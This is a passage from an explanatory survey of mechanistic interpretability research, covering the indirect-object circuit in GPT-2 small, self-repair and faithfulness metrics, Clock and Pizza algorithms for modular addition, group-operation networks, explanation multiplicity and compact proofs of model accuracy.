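Name movers then copy the name. On average, they give "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues also tested copying separately from attention by multiplying the vector for a name, taken after the first MLP layer, by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

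The two negative name movers attend in the same way as the name movers but write with the opposite sign, so they make the model less confident in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong. Later work found that one of these two heads suppresses copying in many kinds of text.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, much less than expected, because other heads took over. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers, although these heads behave in different ways. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mostly to "John". The negative heads also reduced the logit difference by less than before, and head 10.7 even began to increase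 it.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda examined the effect in several model families and in ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

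Some of this repair needs no backup component at all. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. An ablation often shortens the stream, which lowers S to S′ and makes everything left in the stream count for more. If D is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by:

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

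Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 0.21, because the 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this effect. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally erase some of what a head writes and have less to erase when that head is removed.

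A similar mechanism partly explains the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda cite work by McDougall and colleagues that links these heads to copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logits of names promoted earlier. Such a head has less to suppress once the name movers are removed, which fits the change in head 10.7.

The amount of repair varied greatly across heads and tokens, and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so removing a head improved the prediction. No single correction factor can therefore convert an ablation result into a measure of a head's true importance. Kadem and Zheng trace this problem to the assumption, behind many ablation studies, that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present.

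### Three tests of the circuit

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues needed more than a list of heads with large effects. They tested the circuit in isolation by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts from the same template. The averages keep what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and remove information about which name is repeated.

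**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of it.

A circuit is **complete** if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough. An explanation that includes only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model reveals the omission, because the explanation fails and the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore removed sets of heads from both and compared the results. Random sets and whole classes produced only small gaps, but a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different classes. One contained two name movers,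 two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not explain what such sets had in common.

**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. To test each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove so that removing the tested head as well would change the logit difference. For example, with the other three induction heads gone, removing head 5.5 lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head passed, but the threshold was low. Two of the backup heads changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

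Faithfulness alone can establish little, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear-cut members of the other classes. This smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. It did clearly worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

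The tests also leave the MLP layers in place but don't explain what those layers do. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers changed the logit difference to −1.1, meaning that the wrong name got the higher logit. The circuit describes how attention heads move the relevant information, but it doesn't cover everything the model needs for the task.

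### How the score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87 per cent also depends on seemingly minor choices, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead gave a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because this test best matches the original claim. Replacing outputs with those from a single three-name prompt, instead of an average, lowered the score. So did ablating heads at every position, including those where they are supposed to matter in the circuit.

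The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98 per cent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average 538 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. As in this example, the second gives substantially higher scores on their circuit.

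Miller and colleagues think the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so they do not single out one method as correct. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The connection seems unnecessary if its value is replaced with one from another text, since the positions are the same, but essential if its value is replaced with zeros, which removes the position information. Similarly, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name should use zero ablation, while one who takes that decision for granted should use averages.

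This is a reasonable defence of the original test, since Wang and colleagues chose averages over three-name prompts to keep general grammatical information. However, it does not address the variation between prompts. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Even with the method held fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

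These results also affect the circuit's use as a benchmark. Researchers often judge automated methods by how many of a published circuit's parts they recover, but a method that uses a different ablation may correctly find different parts. Another problem is that an AI agent that reports this circuit may simply be repeating what it learned in training. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 was asked about the circuit and described its main classes of head and named two of the induction heads, though it credited the work to Anthropic.

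### When both names are repeated

If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it favour the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The prediction was correct, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

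The result also raises a problem, because discarding both names leaves nothing to output, yet the model was still right about three-quarters of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the full model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The columns show average logit differences, and the expanded circuit includes connections that they added later:

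| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Expanded circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When "Mary" appears three times in the prompt, the original circuit's logit difference is 259 per cent of the full model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original circuit, the only route into the duplicate-token heads starts at the second "John", so the test replaces the routes from all other positions with averages. The circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. Since "John" is always the wrong answer, the ablation in effect reveals the correct one. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends much more to "John".

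Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing connections from the extra occurrences of "Mary", adding 10 for each occurrence to the original 110. The expanded circuits recovered 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference. Path patching across the whole model revealed no other heads important enough to include. All 26 heads were still in use, and the same detection and suppression steps now acted on both names.

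It is only partly clear how the model usually picks the right name in these prompts. Even in the full model, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the repeated "John", which favours "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. The experiments support the roles Wang and colleagues gave the heads, but show that the three-step procedure describes the model accurately only when one name is repeated.

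### Patching a direction instead of a head

The position signal found by Wang and colleagues has two main values, depending on which name came first. A single direction in the model's activations could carry it. To test a direction v, researchers can patch only the part of an activation that lies along it:

patched activation = b + (vᵀa − vᵀb) v

Here b is the activation on the current prompt, a is the activation on the other prompt, and v has length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction.

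Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to push the second to a value it never normally takes, which makes the direction appear to carry the input.

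Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to look for directions that carry the position signal. One search covered the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the circuit. The other covered the residual stream after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the average preference switches to the wrong name.

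| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues used the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was genuine. The S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction, which independently supports the account of the position signal.

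Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part would also reject directions that everyone accepts. In the small network, the third unit plainly carries the input, but part of its direction lies in the space that the output ignores. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this accuracy measure is too strict, because several components share the signal and three effects of this size together would change the answer.

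The calculation by Wu and colleagues shows that this test is not reliable alone, but it does not explain the other evidence. Patching all the hidden units in the small network changes the output to 5, but patching the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 does not move the answer towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the direction's role is learned. They acknowledge that the layer could still contain two meaningful signals that cancel out, but consider this unlikely. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update at a position must pass through, and checking a direction's role in other ways.

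### Two heads instead of 26

A much smaller circuit can solve a simplified version of the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, the one-layer model that always chose the right name had only two heads. The first wrote roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the second wrote roughly the right name minus the wrong one:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 Mary

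The division was imperfect because the second head also wrote some of the sum. Without position information, a model of the same size reached only about 70 per cent accuracy. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the same components must serve many tasks.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. There were only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The names always stood in the same positions, and the model had no other text to predict. GPT-2 small has to handle different sentence structures with heads it also uses for other tasks. The experiment does show that the basic task doesn't require backup heads, negative heads or a chain of several layers.

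Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, look for smaller units inside the heads of models trained on ordinary text. They split a head's matrix M into a sum by singular value decomposition:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an OV matrix, each term connects one direction that the head reads to one that it writes, and σ gives the connection's strength. The method assigns every term a mask between 0 and 1, then adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few terms as possible. On the name task, a small set of directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour, and heads from the known circuit received higher weights than others. Several of these directions were within the same name mover, and Ahmad and colleagues interpret them as separate subfunctions.

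The decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, even if the model doesn't use them for separate functions, so each proposed function must be tested separately. For gendered pronouns, the researchers showed that scaling particular directions could shift predictions between "he" and "she", but other directions remained hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, "name mover" may therefore describe the combined effect of several operations on one kind of prompt rather than a single function of the head.

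## Addition on a clock: one network, several explanations

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers of GPT-2 small unexplained. Researchers have explained more of a much smaller model, which has one MLP layer and performs a task with well-understood mathematics. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

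The input has three tokens, "a b =", and the model predicts the answer at "=". The model has a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads, 512 neurons and no layer normalisation. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could check the model on all of them. They trained it on 30 per cent of the questions.

### Adding angles

Addition on a 12-hour clock is modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

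The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It combines the cosines and sines using two trigonometric identities, where x and y are the angles of a and b:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each candidate answer c, with angle z, by a third identity:

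cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The score is 1 for the right answer, 2, and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score more than 0.998. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the usual angle. With p = 113 and a weight α_k for each frequency, the logit is approximately:

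logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

On the 12-hour clock, adding a second circle with k = 5 has this effect:

| Hours from the right answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over its closest rival grows from 0.13 to 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights.

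### What the attention and MLP layers do

The identities require products such as cos x cos y. An attention head can supply them because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both can depend on the input. At "=", nearly all the attention goes to a and b, so a head's weight on b is one minus its weight on a. In all four heads, the weight on a is close to:

0.5 + α(cos x − cos y) + β(sin x − sin y)

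Here α and β are constants, and x and y are angles on a circle of one frequency. In two of the heads, the OV circuit writes cosines and sines of that same frequency, so the output contains the products. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns and almost identical OV circuits, so their variations cancel and together they only make the original cosines and sines larger. The answer depends equally on both numbers, so none of these patterns shows that one matters more.

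The two multiplying heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP layer has to produce the products for the other three. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a quadratic formula in the cosines and sines of a single frequency. The output weights extract close approximations of cos(x + y) and sin(x + y) for all five frequencies from the layer's activations.

The ablations support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer's neurons compute its output from its input, although they described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

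### Delayed generalisation

The network fitted its training examples within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking. From the accuracy curve alone, the network appears to learn the rule suddenly.

Nanda and colleagues used what they knew of the finished circuit to look for it in earlier snapshots. Restricted loss is computed from only the part of the logits that comes from the five key frequencies, so it falls once the circuit can give good answers on its own. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

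| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore formed gradually, thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. Accuracy then improved suddenly when the network discarded its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later version by Varma and colleagues, in which training favours the more efficient of the two solutions. That version correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network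 that has learned the rule returns to memorising when training continues on much less data.

Both measures require a researcher to understand the finished network first, so they can't predict when a new ability will appear. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures the share of the variation in a network's internal features that depends only on a + b, without relying on particular frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and the trigonometric method in an image-generating model, so neither is unique to transformers that read tokens.

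### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and showed that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, attention always gave the two numbers equal weight, so it could average their vectors but not multiply them.

On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle, in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 2 o'clock. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, and doubling gives 60°, which is again 2 o'clock. The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line. The network has to find which line, or thin pair of pizza slices, contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm. It rests on the identity:

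½(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The MLP layer doubles the angle but leaves the midpoint's distance from the centre unchanged, so the score for answer c is:

|cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.5 for 9 + 5. For 10 + 4 and 11 + 5, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is at the centre and every possible answer scores zero, including the correct answers, 2 and 4. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some are close enough to cause errors. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8 per cent with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4 per cent with three.

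This difference made the two algorithms easy to tell apart. In the network with equal attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between equal and fully learned. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock rather than the Pizza, though wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Some networks seemed to combine the two. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. The Clock is therefore a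 good account of the original network but not of how transformers in general learn to add.

### How neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles angles. They also suggested a simple way it could do this, which is to compute |cos t| − |sin t|, a close approximation of cos 2t. The network's neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two of them can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

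Trained networks do something more elaborate, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out for Pizza networks. Each neuron has a main frequency and its own phase φ, a fixed shift in angle. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s = (x + y)/2 is the angle to double. It then adds an amount proportional to cos(z + 2φ) to the logit of each answer. The neurons' phases lie at roughly even intervals around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral:

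∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − z), with φ running from −π to π

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The method works because cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave adds a component with twice the frequency. Multiplying by cos(z + 2φ) picks out that component, and the other components average to zero. Since 2s = x + y, the result is the required score.

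In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the phase of each neuron's output was almost exactly twice the phase of its input. They found the account also held for 150 other transformers, and they used it to calculate a limit on the MLP layer's error from the weights, without trying every input. They also found that networks use a second circle, with twice the frequency of the first, to help with nearly opposite numbers. This brings the logits of a Pizza network closer to the Clock formula, so Pizza and Clock are less distinct in practice than in theory.

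### The dispute over group operations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and undoing the result. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock to every finite group.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. In their account, a network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is correct. For rearrangements of five objects, the scores predicted from two representations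 explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in one network's logits. Other networks used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but differ somewhat arbitrarily in its details, which they call weak universality.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 5 to position *a*, and the second moves whatever is in position *b* to position 1. Together, they move object 5 to position 1 only if *a* and *b* are the same. A neuron can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions for one rearrangement and the opposite values for the other. The two values cancel when the positions match. Enough of these tests identify the combined rearrangement. The rearrangements that move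 a given object to a given position form a coset, and almost every neuron responded to cosets of some kind.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They argued that the logits resemble Chughtai and colleagues' formula because counting shared cosets produces similar numbers. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that neurons would respond to negative as well as positive mismatches. The loss fell, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account doesn't.

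Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier papers correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of those vectors. This explains why neurons respond both to cosets and to single representations. It also explains why networks learn one of two representations much more often than the other, even though their matrices are the same size. The more common one needs only 5 vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

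Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then tried to derive accuracy guarantees from each explanation. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while their version of the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account could not be correct, and the results again appeared to support it. Passing those interventions was therefore only weak evidence that an explanation was right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

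### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, for example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify it. A prime such as 113 can't be split this way, but a neuron can still respond to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

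The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

This is a convincing account of what the networks have in common. But it leaves out the Pizza's trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which a researcher would need to know to predict its mistakes. So whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on what the explanation is for.

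### Searching for every explanation

The disagreements so far were between explanations that were incomplete or that described different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether one network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

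They first tried every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They then started with an algorithm instead and looked for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. They tested these candidates by checking whether activation patching changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted.

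| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect ways to locate two candidate algorithms in the network | 159 |

The last two numbers are underestimates, because the readings leave out gates spread over several neurons and Méloux and colleagues tested only two of the 56 XOR algorithms they listed. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. None of these networks had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not solve the problem.

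The argument about the Clock and the Pizza suggests that some of these explanations may be one algorithm described at different levels. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only explanations of the same kind. But they also count explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons as incompatible, so their totals overstate how many different algorithms they found.

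The reply doesn't remove the problem, because both candidate algorithms passed the test in the same network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Calling both XOR only restates the task, while their intermediate steps differ, and so does what the neurons would be computing. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that only predicts and controls a network's behaviour may be enough for some purposes.

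Stricter tests can rule out some of the alternatives. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small can expose a circuit that leaves out a duplicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a minimal case, a network with two units that each copy the input. Intervening on one unit at a time helps there, but preferring the smallest circuit doesn't, because either unit alone is enough and the two candidates are the same size.

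*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its title suggests that circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation, which would be more reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists this pattern as "phantom specialisation". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language model. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

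## Finding the largest number: an explanation turned into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared explanations of group networks by the accuracy each could guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced this method a few months earlier in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a simpler task. Their transformers read a short list of whole numbers and output the largest. Someone who understands how such a model works should be able to prove it is accurate without running it on every possible list.

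The models have one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP layer, biases or layer normalisation. The residual stream has 32 dimensions. In the main experiments, each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, and the model gives its answer at the last position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

### Attending to the largest number

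As in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, the logits are the sum of a direct path and the head's output. The QK circuit gives larger numbers higher scores. On average, the score rises by 1.24 with each step up, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The last number in the list supplies the query, but its value hardly affects the scores.

For the list 2, 7, 5, these averages give:

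| Number | Score, relative to 2 | Exponentiated score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 6.18 | 483 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 41 | 0.078 |

The OV circuit then copies the number the head attends to, raising that number's logit above the others by about 21.7 on average. If the gap were always this size, the head would add 20.0 to the logit of 7 and 1.7 to the logit of 5, leaving 7 well ahead. The hardest lists contain several copies of the next-largest possible number. In 7, 6, 6, 6, the 7 gets an attention weight of 0.53 and the three 6s share 0.47, which cuts the lead to about 1.5.

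The trained models follow this account closely but not perfectly. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, though only about 0.01 per cent of lists consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the list have little effect. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

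Each proof consists of a computer program, which takes a model's weights and outputs a number, and a written argument, which shows that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The written argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They don't count the time researchers spend studying the model.

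Without understanding the model, one can prove with no computation that its accuracy is at least 0 per cent, or find its exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ lists (about 16.8 million), which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ operations. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes the options in between. Running an accurate model on half the lists guarantees an accuracy of about 50 per cent, so the guarantee grows in proportion to the computation. A good explanation should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation.

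Wherever the explanation doesn't specify something, the program uses the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Faithfulness scores and causal scrubbing instead use averages or values from other inputs, so they can miss rare failures that a proof has to account for.

### From millions of lists to fewer cases

The first large saving comes from the way attention adds up contributions from each number in the list. Take the list 2, 3, 7, 5 and some wrong answer. If we ignore position and keep 7 as the largest number and 5 as the last, each number contributes a fixed amount for or against that answer. The wrong answer beats 7 only if the total is positive. The total for 2, 3, 7, 5 is the average of the totals for 2, 2, 7, 5 and 3, 3, 7, 5, so if the model gets both of those lists right, it must get the original right too.

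The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order. This proof is called cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every list, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy partly because the program counts a list as wrong if any of its simplified versions fails.

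Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program can treat them as a group and assume that the head copies the most harmful member. This reduces the computation to about 2²¹ operations but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2 per cent. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were variants of this one.

| Proof | Operations | Average guarantee | Unexplained dimensions |
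|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main direction | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Also limit the attention error without multiplying out the matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column is a rough count of the values that the program must still look up case by case, given the explanation. Checking every list involves 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion values. The cubic proof needs about as many values as three 64-by-64 tables contain, one each for attention, copying and the direct path.

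The table shows that proofs based on more understanding are shorter but give lower guarantees. The guarantees would probably be lower even if the explanation were good, because simplifying a model almost always loses something. A fairer comparison uses the same type of proof across different models. Some proofs treat the attention scores as varying in a single direction, which is truer of some models than of others. Models that fitted this description better had higher guarantees from the same type of proof. For one type, the closeness of the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

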